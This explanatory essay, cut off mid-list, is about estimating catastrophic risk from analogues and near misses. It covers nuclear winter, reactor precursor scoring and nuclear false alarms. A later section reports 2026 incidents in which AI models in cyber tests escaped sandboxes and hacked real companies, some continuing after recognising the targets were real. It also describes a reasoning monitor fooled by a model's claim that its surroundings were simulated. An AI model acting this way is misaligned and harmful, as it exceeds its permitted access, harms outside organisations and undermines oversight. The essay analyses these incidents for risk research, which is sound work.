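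The fire tested the rise of smoke and part of its decay, but the plume was too small for anyone to measure its effect on the climate. The study therefore could not support the larger conclusion that some scientists drew from it. Michael Mills, an atmospheric scientist who did not take part, told the magazine Eos that it showed for the first time that models predicting devastating global effects from a regional nuclear war are accurate. A nuclear winter requires every step in the predicted sequence to happen, so one failed test could undermine the prediction, while a passed test rules out only one way it could be wrong. The same is true of models of AI risk that depend on a sequence of steps.

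### Comparing smoke with soot

Working out how far the 2017 fire was from a nuclear war takes some care, because war scenarios usually state the mass of soot, and the headline figure for the fire is the mass of all its smoke. Yu and colleagues estimated that 0.3 million tonnes of smoke reached the stratosphere. Two per cent of that is 6,000 tonnes of soot. (One of their graphs carries a label of 12,000 tonnes, but the text and the arithmetic agree on 6,000.)

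Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* describes the whole 300,000 tons as soot. It then gives scenarios of 15 million tons for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million for one between the United States and Russia. Many studies of a regional war use a lower figure, 5 million tonnes. The confusion makes the gap look 50 times smaller than it is:

| Soot in the war scenario | Multiple of the soot from the 2017 fire | Apparent multiple if all the smoke counts as soot |
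|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 830 | 17 |
| 15 million tonnes | 2,500 | 50 |
| 150 million tonnes | 25,000 | 500 |

A clue to the error is Yu's statement, quoted in the article, that the fire was about 10,000 times smaller than a nuclear war. That ratio fits the middle column but is far outside the range in the last one.

Some steps in nuclear winter models require less extrapolation than others. Self-lofting begins in individual plumes, and studies typically assume that each weapon dropped on a city would put about 50,000 tonnes of soot into the air. That is only eight times the amount from the 2017 fire, so the fire is a reasonable test of the early rise of a single plume. Cooling, however, depends on the total soot from all the plumes. The National Academies committee suggests roughly 0.27°C of peak global cooling per million tonnes of soot for small injections. At that rate, the soot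 from the 2017 fire would have cooled the planet by less than 0.002°C.

The difference in composition may matter more than the difference in size. Many simulations of nuclear war assume that the smoke is pure soot, and in them it rises to 50 kilometres or more, where particles take much longer to fall out. No observed plume has behaved this way. The National Academies committee says the share of soot in smoke from a burning city is not well established, and treats it as one of the main uncertainties in how high the smoke would rise and how long it would last.

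### Australia and the share of smoke that gets through

The Australian fires of 2019–20 were a larger test. Isolated bubbles of smoke reached 35 kilometres, but most of the smoke stayed below about 22 kilometres and warmed the air around it by less than 4°C. By contrast, a 2008 study simulated 1 and 5 million tonnes of pure soot and found warming of around 80°C near the top of the stratosphere.

The National Academies committee calls the Australian fires an important benchmark and describes their roughly 1 million tonnes of smoke as similar to the smaller injections in studies of regional war. They are similar only in total mass. The best match to the smoke's observed rise had about 2.5% soot, or 25,000 tonnes, which is a fortieth of the soot in the 1-million-tonne simulation. The mild warming over Australia therefore doesn't refute that simulation, because it shows the effect of mostly organic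 smoke, which burning cities may or may not produce.

The committee also used these fires to estimate, in three steps, how much of the smoke from a large fire reaches the stratosphere.

1. Satellite measurements of carbon gases indicate how much vegetation burned, and field studies indicate how many particles each kilogram of it releases. Together they give 7.5 million tonnes of particles, with an uncertainty of 5 million either way.
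2. Three teams used satellites to estimate the particles that reached the stratosphere, and got 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 million tonnes. The average is about 1.1 million.
3. The committee drew random values from both ranges many times and divided one by the other. The average share was 28%, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points.

Dividing the two central estimates gives only 15%. The random draws give a higher average because some of them combine an ordinary amount in the stratosphere with a very low total from the fires. With either figure, the true share could be anything from a few per cent to about half. The committee adds that not all the fires created thunderstorms, so the share was probably higher for the most intense ones. Simulations of nuclear war usually skip this step. They start with soot already in the upper troposphere and lose between a fifth and a third of it as it rises. How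 much soot reaches the upper troposphere depends on the fires, and fire models are often inadequate.

### Pinatubo, Tambora and the cooling link

Volcanic eruptions test the later part of the chain. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines sent about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed droplets of sulphuric acid that reflected sunlight. *Can volcanic super eruptions lead to major cooling?* (Younger, 2024) reports that global temperature fell by about half a degree for two years. The study it describes, *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024), puts the drop at about 0.3°C. Natural swings in temperature make it hard to tell how much of the cooling the volcano caused, even for Pinatubo, the best-observed large eruption.

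The Pinatubo eruption confirmed that a thin layer of particles in the stratosphere can cool the whole planet. It also damaged the ozone layer. Large eruptions reduce rainfall too, particularly in wet tropical regions. Particles from recent tropical eruptions have had a lifetime of about two years. Pinatubo's 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide can't be converted into an equivalent mass of soot, because volcanic droplets mainly reflect light while soot absorbs it. The absorbed light warms the stratosphere and lifts the soot higher. The National Academies committee therefore compares optical depth, a measure of how much light a layer blocks, and uses eruptions as a baseline for smoke that blocks a similar amount.

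Large nuclear scenarios go far beyond that baseline. At 0.27°C per million tonnes, 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the Earth by 40°C, which no model predicts. Each additional tonne cools the Earth less, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, there is little left for more smoke to block. A curve the committee fitted to the simulations levels off at about 10°C. The Pinatubo eruption was too small to show where the cooling per tonne starts to fall.

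The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, was larger. The following year became known as the "year without a summer", with heavy rain in central Europe and then famine. This is the nearest thing to a test of the last link, from cooling to hunger. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, dispute much of the usual story. For example, historians have blamed a drought caused by Tambora for the first global cholera pandemic, but weather records from Bengal show no abnormal monsoon at the time. Europe did have a cold, wet year and a famine, but it is much harder to establish how much the volcano contributed to the rain and how much the rain contributed to the famine.

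### From Pinatubo to super-eruptions

Extrapolating from one volcano to a bigger one is also uncertain, though it might seem safer than extrapolating from a volcano to a war. The Toba eruption is the usual test case. Estimates of its sulphur dioxide emissions range from 70 million to 6.6 billion tonnes, and earlier models of eruptions near the middle of that range gave global cooling of 2°C to more than 8°C.

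McGraw and colleagues trace most of this disagreement to the size of the droplets. Small droplets reflect more sunlight for each tonne of sulphur, while large ones reflect less and trap more of the heat leaving the Earth. A common approximation is

R = 0.55 × (M/18)ᵏ,

where R is the average droplet radius at its peak in thousandths of a millimetre, M is the mass of sulphur dioxide in millions of tonnes, and 0.55 and 18 are the values for Pinatubo. If extra sulphur always forms new droplets, k is 0 and the radius never changes. If it all settles on the same number of droplets, k is 1/3, because a droplet's volume grows with the cube of its radius.

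For an eruption of 2 billion tonnes, 111 times as much as Pinatubo, the droplets' radius could be anywhere between 0.55 and 2.6 micrometres. The amount of light they intercept is roughly proportional to their total mass divided by their radius, so it would be 111 times Pinatubo's at the smallest radius and 23 times at the largest, before counting the heat they trap. When McGraw and colleagues ran a climate model across this range, the results went from extreme cooling to widespread warming. Pinatubo can't show how droplet size changes with mass, because it is a single eruption. Ice cores don't help either, since the droplets have merged and compacted by the time they are buried.

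To narrow the range, the team used the 1257 eruption of Mount Samalas in Indonesia, the largest for which tree rings record the temperature. Using the droplet sizes that best fit those records, they concluded that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C however large the eruption. This could explain why Toba seems to have done humans so little harm. But the limit is extrapolated from Samalas, which released perhaps 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. It depends on the same scaling holding for far larger eruptions, and on the tree rings being right.

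McGraw and Polvani examined that second assumption by comparing climate models with tree rings for the three largest eruptions of the past thousand years: Samalas, one in 1458 from an unidentified volcano, and Tambora. Tree rings mostly show summers up to 1°C cooler over northern land outside the tropics. The models usually show more cooling, sometimes several times as much, and one shows a drop of more than 5°C after Samalas. Three of the four models in the main comparison used identical data on the volcanic particles but produced different estimates of how much energy the Earth lost.

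Tree rings could understate the cooling, because growth may reach a minimum in very cold summers and wood carries over some effects from earlier years. McGraw and Polvani think the models are more likely to be wrong, since plausible changes to droplet size make their results match the tree rings. They simulated the Samalas eruption with two versions of one model that differed only in droplet size, and the version with more cooling also produced much larger changes in rainfall. Even in the version with less cooling, up to 30% of the world's land had seasons outside the temperature range of the previous century.

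This is a reason to be cautious about models of nuclear winter, though it does not show that they overestimate cooling too. The volcanic error may be specific to sulphuric acid droplets, in which case it would not apply to soot. But soot has other uncertainties, including the size and shape of its particles, and the National Academies committee doubts that models of war smoke will improve faster than models of sulphate, which remain uncertain after 30 years of work. The committee's estimate that 5 million tonnes of soot would cause a peak cooling of 1.4°C plus or minus 0.2°C is therefore less certain than the narrow range suggests. The three studies behind it used closely related versions of one climate model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

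### One eruption and continuous shading

Pinatubo is also the standard analogue for a form of solar geoengineering in which aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset global warming. Both work by nearly the same mechanism, but a single eruption is a poor guide because the two differ in duration.

Land cools within weeks when sunlight weakens, but the upper ocean takes about ten years to adjust. If the ocean closes a constant fraction of the remaining temperature gap each year, it completes 18% of the change in two years and 63% in ten. Even if Pinatubo's particles had stayed at full strength for two years, most of the ocean cooling that continuous shading would cause would not yet have happened. Using the temperature drop after Pinatubo as a direct estimate of the effect of continuous shading would therefore give too low a figure. The estimated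 rainfall pattern would also be wrong, because the temperature contrast between land and sea helps drive the monsoons. An eruption changes that contrast by cooling the land much more than the sea, but under continuous shading the sea has time to catch up.

Droplet size is another problem. An eruption puts its sulphur into fairly clean air, while a geoengineering programme would keep adding sulphur to air that already contains droplets. Some of the new sulphur would condense on those droplets and make them larger, so each additional tonne might reflect less sunlight than a tonne from Pinatubo did. These two differences bias the estimate in opposite directions, and one eruption doesn't show which effect is larger. Luis Millán, a NASA atmospheric scientist who was not involved in the super-eruption study, told Younger that the uncertainty about particles was another reason to think this kind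 of geoengineering was a long way from viable.

Because the ocean responds slowly, an estimate of nuclear winter scaled from Pinatubo's brief effect would miss part of the cooling. In simulations, soot weakens sunlight for 7 to 10 years, and the cooling peaks two to four years after the war. The National Academies committee rejects geoengineering research as an analogue for war smoke because the usual proposals involve reflective sulphate rather than carbon that absorbs light.

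### Where the analogues run out

The committee trusts analogues more for some links in the causal chain than for others. It relies on eruptions as evidence of how stratospheric particles affect climate and ozone, and calls volcanoes and wildfires the two important natural analogues for how smoke would behave in the stratosphere. It recommends that modellers test their simulations of rising smoke against thunderstorms created by wildfires. It is more doubtful about using wildfires to estimate how much soot city smoke would contain. It says past urban fires may be "poor analogs" for modern ones because building materials, city layouts and fire safety have changed. Assessments of the effects on rivers and lakes rely mainly on evidence from eruptions, and the committee describes knowledge of these effects as severely limited.

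The dispute over nuclear winter is mostly about these weakly tested links. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split that has lasted since the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would probably cause severe cooling. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, have generally argued that it would not, or that nobody can tell. In the 1980s, Sagan argued that even a country that won a nuclear war would suffer from its effects on the climate, and the physicist Edward Teller of Livermore replied that those effects were too uncertain to know.

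The two sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. For the widely studied regional war, Toon, Robock and others start with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere. A 2018 simulation from Los Alamos, which modelled the spread of the fire as well as the rise of the smoke, put about 0.8 million tonnes into the stratosphere. By the committee's rough factor, peak cooling would be 1.4°C with the first figure and about 0.2°C with the second.

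The case for the lower figure is that many targets would be suburbs with little to burn, and that collapsed buildings burn more slowly than standing ones. Without enough heat, the fires would not merge into a firestorm, and the smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it, as it did in Kuwait. The case for the higher figure is that dense city centres contain far more fuel, that Hamburg and Hiroshima did have firestorms, and that wildfires have since lifted smoke into the stratosphere. Each argument is sound for some targets, so the average depends on which targets a country would choose and what they contain. Volcanoes and wildfires provide no evidence about either.

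Models also differ in how long the soot would stay up. For 5 million tonnes, the lifetime is two to three years in one model and about eight in another. Pairing the lower amount of soot with the shorter lifetime, and the higher amount with the longer one, gives total exposures (tonnes of soot multiplied by years aloft) that differ by a factor of about 20. That factor does not include any disagreement about the war or the harvests.

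Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' institutional interests have shaped their conclusions, since severe cooling would make a first strike self-defeating and weaken the case for the weapons they design. He also criticises them for not working with civilian researchers. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to both sides. Robock told Eos that he hoped the wildfire study would help to drive policy against nuclear weapons, and Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral. These motives are a reason to check a model's assumptions about fuel and fire, but they can't show which assumptions are correct.

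The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and largely avoided ranking the rival studies, but it found that some earlier work had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than exist today, or the use of a country's entire arsenal when about half is more likely. Its main proposal is that different teams run their models on the same inputs, one link in the causal chain at a time, so that disagreements about fires do not get mixed up with disagreements about climate. Until there is better data on how modern cities burn, it is much easier to defend an estimate of the cooling from a given amount of soot than from a given war. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

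## Near misses and minor accidents as data

A climate model cannot give the yearly probability of a nuclear winter without an estimate of how often nuclear wars start. False alarms and crises that might have led to nuclear war provide some evidence. A *precursor* is a minor event that completes part of the path to a catastrophe, such as a false missile warning, a power cut at a reactor, or an AI system breaking out of a test. Precursors are much more common than the disasters they could turn into, so analysts can use them to estimate how often those disasters will happen.

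### From near misses to a yearly rate

In precursor analysis, the analyst lists the partial failures on record, estimates the chance that each would have led to catastrophe, and adds up those chances. Dividing the total by the years of operation gives a yearly rate.

For an invented example, suppose a company has run 100 dams for 20 years and none has burst. Its logs contain 46 incidents:

| Incident | Number | Chance that each would have burst the dam | Expected bursts |
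|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked spillway | 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 |
| Leak through the wall | 5 | 1 in 500 | 0.010 |
| Water almost over the top | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.050 |
| Total | 46 | | 0.064 |

That is 0.064 expected bursts in 2,000 dam-years, or about 1 in 31,000 per dam per year. Laplace's rule, which uses only the fact that no dam has burst, gives 1 in 2,002. Using the incident logs cuts the estimate 16-fold, but the improvement depends on the third column, which is the hardest to fill in. The worst incident accounts for 78% of the total. If its chance of bursting the dam was 1 in 5, the yearly rate is 1 in 9,300, even if the company counted its blocked spillways accurately.

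The sum is also correct only if every burst is preceded by exactly one of the listed incidents. It leaves out an earthquake that destroys a dam without warning, and it double-counts a blocked spillway that sends water almost over the top.

### How the US regulator scores reactor incidents

Nuclear engineers have used this method the longest. They start from a model of how a reactor can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, as the first large-scale attempt to build such a model. The study combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as the loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree supplies the probability for each branch by tracing a system's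 failure back to failures of its parts.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, also disables both generators one time in 1,000, the plant loses all power about once in 9,100 years. Shared causes can therefore matter much more than the reliability of each part. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation, and the fire burned through cables that served many safety systems.

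In 1978 a group that had reviewed the study recommended using its methods on real incidents. The NRC responded in 1979 by setting up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That accident had a precursor in 1977, when the kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and the operators closed the valve in time. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme mainly estimates the risk from all US plants together, so it can use an incident at one plant as evidence about the danger at another.

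On 24 July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project nuclear plant lost its connection to the grid. It shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and backup water pumps started as they should. To score such an event, analysts take a computer model of the plant, set outside power to "failed", leave everything else at its normal failure rate, and add up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that end in damage to the reactor core. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a total of 4 in a million for this event. For a fault that lasts for weeks, such as a broken generator, the score is how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that time.

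Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24. The final list has ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection instead of a report. An event usually needs a score of one in a million to count as a precursor, but some plants have a higher threshold for sudden events. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire. That event scored 6 in a million, more than the one at South Texas, but it does not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for such events is 18 in a million. Because thresholds differ in this way, the number of precursors is a poor measure of risk.

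The scores are also very unequal. The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period, and two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The earlier record is even more unequal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, and that only three, including the Browns Ferry fire, scored above 0.1. If every precursor counts at the lowest score in its band, those three make up at least three quarters of the total. As with epidemics, a few large events dominate the sum, so a decade without one can make an industry look safer than it is.

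### Predicted and actual meltdowns

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one. There have been five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. (This leaves out several smaller accidents that melted some fuel.)

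How badly the prediction failed depends on how one counts the meltdowns. If they happen independently at the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of five or more is 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, and the chance of three or more separate accidents is 8%. The study also analysed only two American plants, neither of which was a Soviet design or stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the predicted rate gives a 22% chance of at least one. That record is consistent with the prediction, but it can't confirm a rate that low.

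The first precursor report, Minarick and Kukielka (1982), put the frequency of severe core damage in the 1970s at between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, at least 30 times the study's figure. American plants have had no meltdown since, so either the estimate was too high or the plants became safer. Both are plausible, and operators did make many changes after Three Mile Island. Any precursor record is difficult to use for prediction, because a well-run industry fixes the faults that its precursors reveal.

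### Rerunning past events

Insurers have developed a related method for natural disasters and terrorism. In *Reimagining history* (2017), the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company RMS argue that the past is only one of many ways events could have gone. Modellers who calibrate on what happened all rely on the same chance outcomes. The report recommends asking how a past event could have turned out worse, which it calls a downward counterfactual. An analyst identifies details that depended on chance, such as a storm's track or the hour an earthquake struck, varies them, and calculates the loss each time.

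Suppose a storm passes just offshore and does $1 billion of damage, but had a 10% chance of hitting a city and doing $50 billion. Its average loss over the tracks it could have taken is $5.9 billion, and that is the figure to use in a model. An insurer that uses $1 billion will set its premiums too low.

The method can also exaggerate the risk if analysts rerun only the near misses. Suppose one of ten such storms hits the city. The actual losses are $59 billion, and rerunning all ten storms also gives $59 billion on average. But if the analyst reruns the nine misses and leaves the hit at its full $50 billion, the total is $103 billion. Analysts also need to rerun the disasters that happened, since those might have gone better. Adding up reactor scores has this flaw if Three Mile Island is scored as 1 because its core did melt, while every other stuck valve is scored by its chance of causing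 a meltdown.

### False alarms of nuclear war

The longest-running argument about near misses is about nuclear weapons. In November 1979, a training exercise on American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack, until officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm.

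*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), from the think tank Chatham House, describes 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. It concludes that the risk was higher than people had thought and that individual judgement often prevented disaster. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais replied in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) that the close calls were less close than the stories suggest. He attributes the absence of nuclear war to human prudence and effective controls on the weapons.

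The two sides disagree about the score that precursor analysis would give each case, meaning its chance of ending in nuclear use. If each of the 13 cases had a 1-in-10 chance, the average risk since 1962 was about 2% a year. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, it was 0.02%. The fact that none of the cases ended in nuclear use does little to settle the disagreement, because even a 21% chance per case would leave a 5% probability of getting through all 13. By the usual 5% standard, the record rules out only scores above 21%.

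The 1979 alarm ended because officers compared it with independent sensors, as the procedure required, which supports Tertrais. Petrov's decision is harder to classify. He went against the system's warning, but his superiors and the ground radars remained as checks before any launch. An analyst who treats each of these as an independent safeguard will get a very low score. The score will be much higher if the analyst thinks that tired officers in a tense year would all have leaned towards believing the alarm, just as a shared fault makes it much more likely that two generators fail together. Reactor analysts can look up the failure rate of a diesel generator, but nobody has comparable data on how generals respond to alarms. The list of cases is also incomplete, since governments keep such episodes secret and some become public only decades later.

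A near miss is evidence of both danger and safety, because it shows that a dangerous situation can arise and that the safeguards stopped it in that case. A larger number of near misses suggests that the safeguards are needed more often, but it is also some evidence that they work.

### AI models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 AI developers found precursors of their own. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Meta confirmed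 a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and so did Google, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

All four Anthropic incidents happened in exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The table summarises both accounts.

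| Model | What it did | What stopped it, or failed to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The public registry removed the package within about an hour, but the model was preparing another when its session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and took user data | In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and continued |
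| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated companies' systems after its own target went offline | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after its target became unreachable | It tried eight times to abandon the task but had no means of doing so |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. The OpenAI case was larger. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about 1,200 separate agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and nobody knows why. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after other agents had taken control of one of its computing clusters.

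These events caused harm, so they were accidents as well as near misses. They matter as precursors because the models completed steps that a catastrophe might also require. The models got out of a test environment, used stolen credentials and, in OpenAI's case, worked together without permission.

### Estimating the chance of escalation

An analyst would like to score each break-in, as Hunter does for the power cut in Texas. AI incidents have one advantage over nuclear crises here because researchers can rerun them. They restore the record of a run up to a chosen moment, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it does the same thing. This shows what else the actual decision-maker might have done, which historians can't test with Petrov.

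Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where it had backed off. The model stopped within ten further actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. In another set of replays, they gave it a command for ending a task it could no longer complete, and it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that providing this simple command could have prevented the incident.

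The 5.5% rate is harder to extrapolate to a longer run. If every stretch of ten actions brings an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would end within about 120 actions and 95% within about 530. The original run had more than 1,300 actions, so on that assumption the model would very probably have stopped at some point. But if the model makes essentially the same decision each time, about 94% of runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The replays are also imperfect because another model has to simulate the outside world's responses.

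Even a reliable figure would give only the chance that the attack continued. An AI takeover, or even a major cyber disaster, would take further steps, and there is no agreed list of them. A reactor analyst, by contrast, knows which safety systems are left once the power fails. Jackson and colleagues note that this kind of analysis assumes people can specify most failures in advance, which is a poor fit for AI models in open-ended settings. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, add that fault trees and event trees may be too simple by themselves, because an AI catastrophe would also involve economic and political forces.

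The outcomes of AI incidents are little help in estimating the chance that one escalates to catastrophe. Anthropic's four cases, one each from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported while testing Mythos 5 make at least eight, none of which led to a catastrophe. By the same calculation as for the nuclear alarms, that rules out only a chance of escalation above 31% per incident. The true chance of a takeover from any of them was surely far lower. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. These findings suggest that escalation was unlikely, but they can't establish whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, so its value below 31% is unknown.

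The frequency of break-ins is also uncertain, because it is unclear what counts as an opportunity. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other incident of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. Neither figure measures how often models attack outsiders when a test both invites an attack and leaves the internet open. That rate would be much higher. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found no such attacks in an initial scan of its own evaluations, but that result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests gave models the opportunity.

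Anthropic used the records of these incidents to check whether several safeguards would have stopped them. The filters on one of its released products would have blocked all three incidents it tested. However, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this argument. The same error caused both the model's restraint and the monitor to fail, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk. Such shared failures may be common in AI systems, where one model often supervises another.

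The interpretation of an incident can also change after the first report. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model has harmful aims, and that closer study has usually turned up innocent explanations. In this case, closer study made the models' behavior look worse. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In one check, Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's own run, one piece at a time. The model judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run it had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. An analyst who scored the incidents in July would have had to raise the scores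 in September.

### What incident databases count and miss

US nuclear reactor operators must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC scores the serious ones by a common method and keeps every precursor since the programme began in a public database, as its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes. AI has no comparable system. The public AI Incident Database and a similar OECD monitor collect mainly news reports of harm, including wrongful arrests, faked videos and crashes of self-driving cars. Their totals depend on what journalists notice and are willing to cover. Neither records how many times people used AI without incident, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents.

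Incident reports are weakest for the events that matter most here. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as a model's reasoning. Without that reasoning, nobody could have told whether Mythos 5 had noticed that its targets were real. Many incidents also happen inside companies. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens in a 2026 report and has called on developers to log them systematically and investigate the worst. Even a company that searches its own records can miss some. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Its second search found all four and no others as severe, which suggests that this part of the record is now fairly complete. However, a Claude model did much of the reading and may share the blind spots of the models it was checking.

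Insurers and security researchers have better data on ordinary cyberattacks. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, fitted a power law to the number of personal records stolen in each breach and got a tail exponent of about 0.7. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found that a log-normal curve fitted the sizes of American breaches, and that breaches had not become larger or more frequent over a decade. As with epidemics, the choice of curve greatly affects estimates for events far larger than any in the data. The number of stolen records is also a poor measure of the damage from an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

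Companies that want to estimate losses in money often use a framework called Factor Analysis of Information Risk. It splits the risk into how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs, then repeatedly draws random values for each to produce a range of yearly losses. Jackson and colleagues object that such frameworks assume human attackers whose methods change slowly, and make no allowance for AI systems that attack on their own or for abilities that improve within months. AI incidents have no established loss curve, and fitting one would be hard because the databases have no common unit of harm. Break-ins that happened only because a test was badly set up are also weak evidence of losses in ordinary use, where the opportunities and safeguards are different.

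### Clusters without a common cause

Analysts with few incidents to study may wrongly see a pattern in several that happen close together. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. Many people suspected AI. According to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Any connection to AI was at most indirect. Organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage.

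Chance alone produces clusters like this more often than people expect. If major outages happen at random, once a week on average, a given week has only a 0.4% chance of five or more. But the chance that at least one week in a year has that many is 17%, and it is higher if any run of seven days counts. Someone who notices the cluster first and calculates the odds afterwards will usually quote the smaller number. The three meltdowns at Fukushima look just as unlikely in such a calculation, but they did have a common cause. Investigators could not have established this by counting events, and did so by tracing each failure back to the tsunami.

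Much of the apparent surge in AI break-ins between July and September 2026 also came from more people searching for them. One of Anthropic's incidents dated from January and others from as early as April, and the company found them because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. A curve fitted to the announcement dates would therefore exaggerate how steeply break-ins rose that summer.

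## Extrapolating from tests of AI systems

Tests give clearer rates than incident reports do, since a developer can run a model thousands of times on chosen tasks and count how often it misbehaves. People often take the result as a sign of something worse. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, has a title that states the inference outright. The small, measured failure is the analogue, and a serious failure in the future is the target event. Getting from one to the other can take three jumps:

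- from a thousand queries to a billion, with the same model and the same kind of use;
- from the test to a different setting, such as a company's real computer network;
- from today's model to a more capable one.

A forecast of AI takeover has to make all three, and evidence that supports one does little for the others.

### More queries to the same model

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends it billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the 3/n limit is 0.3% per query, which would still allow three million harmful answers per billion queries.

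*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring how close each query came to succeeding. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. If the behaviour is giving one specific answer, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise, they can estimate it by repeating the query many times. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts those probabilities.

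1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every test query.
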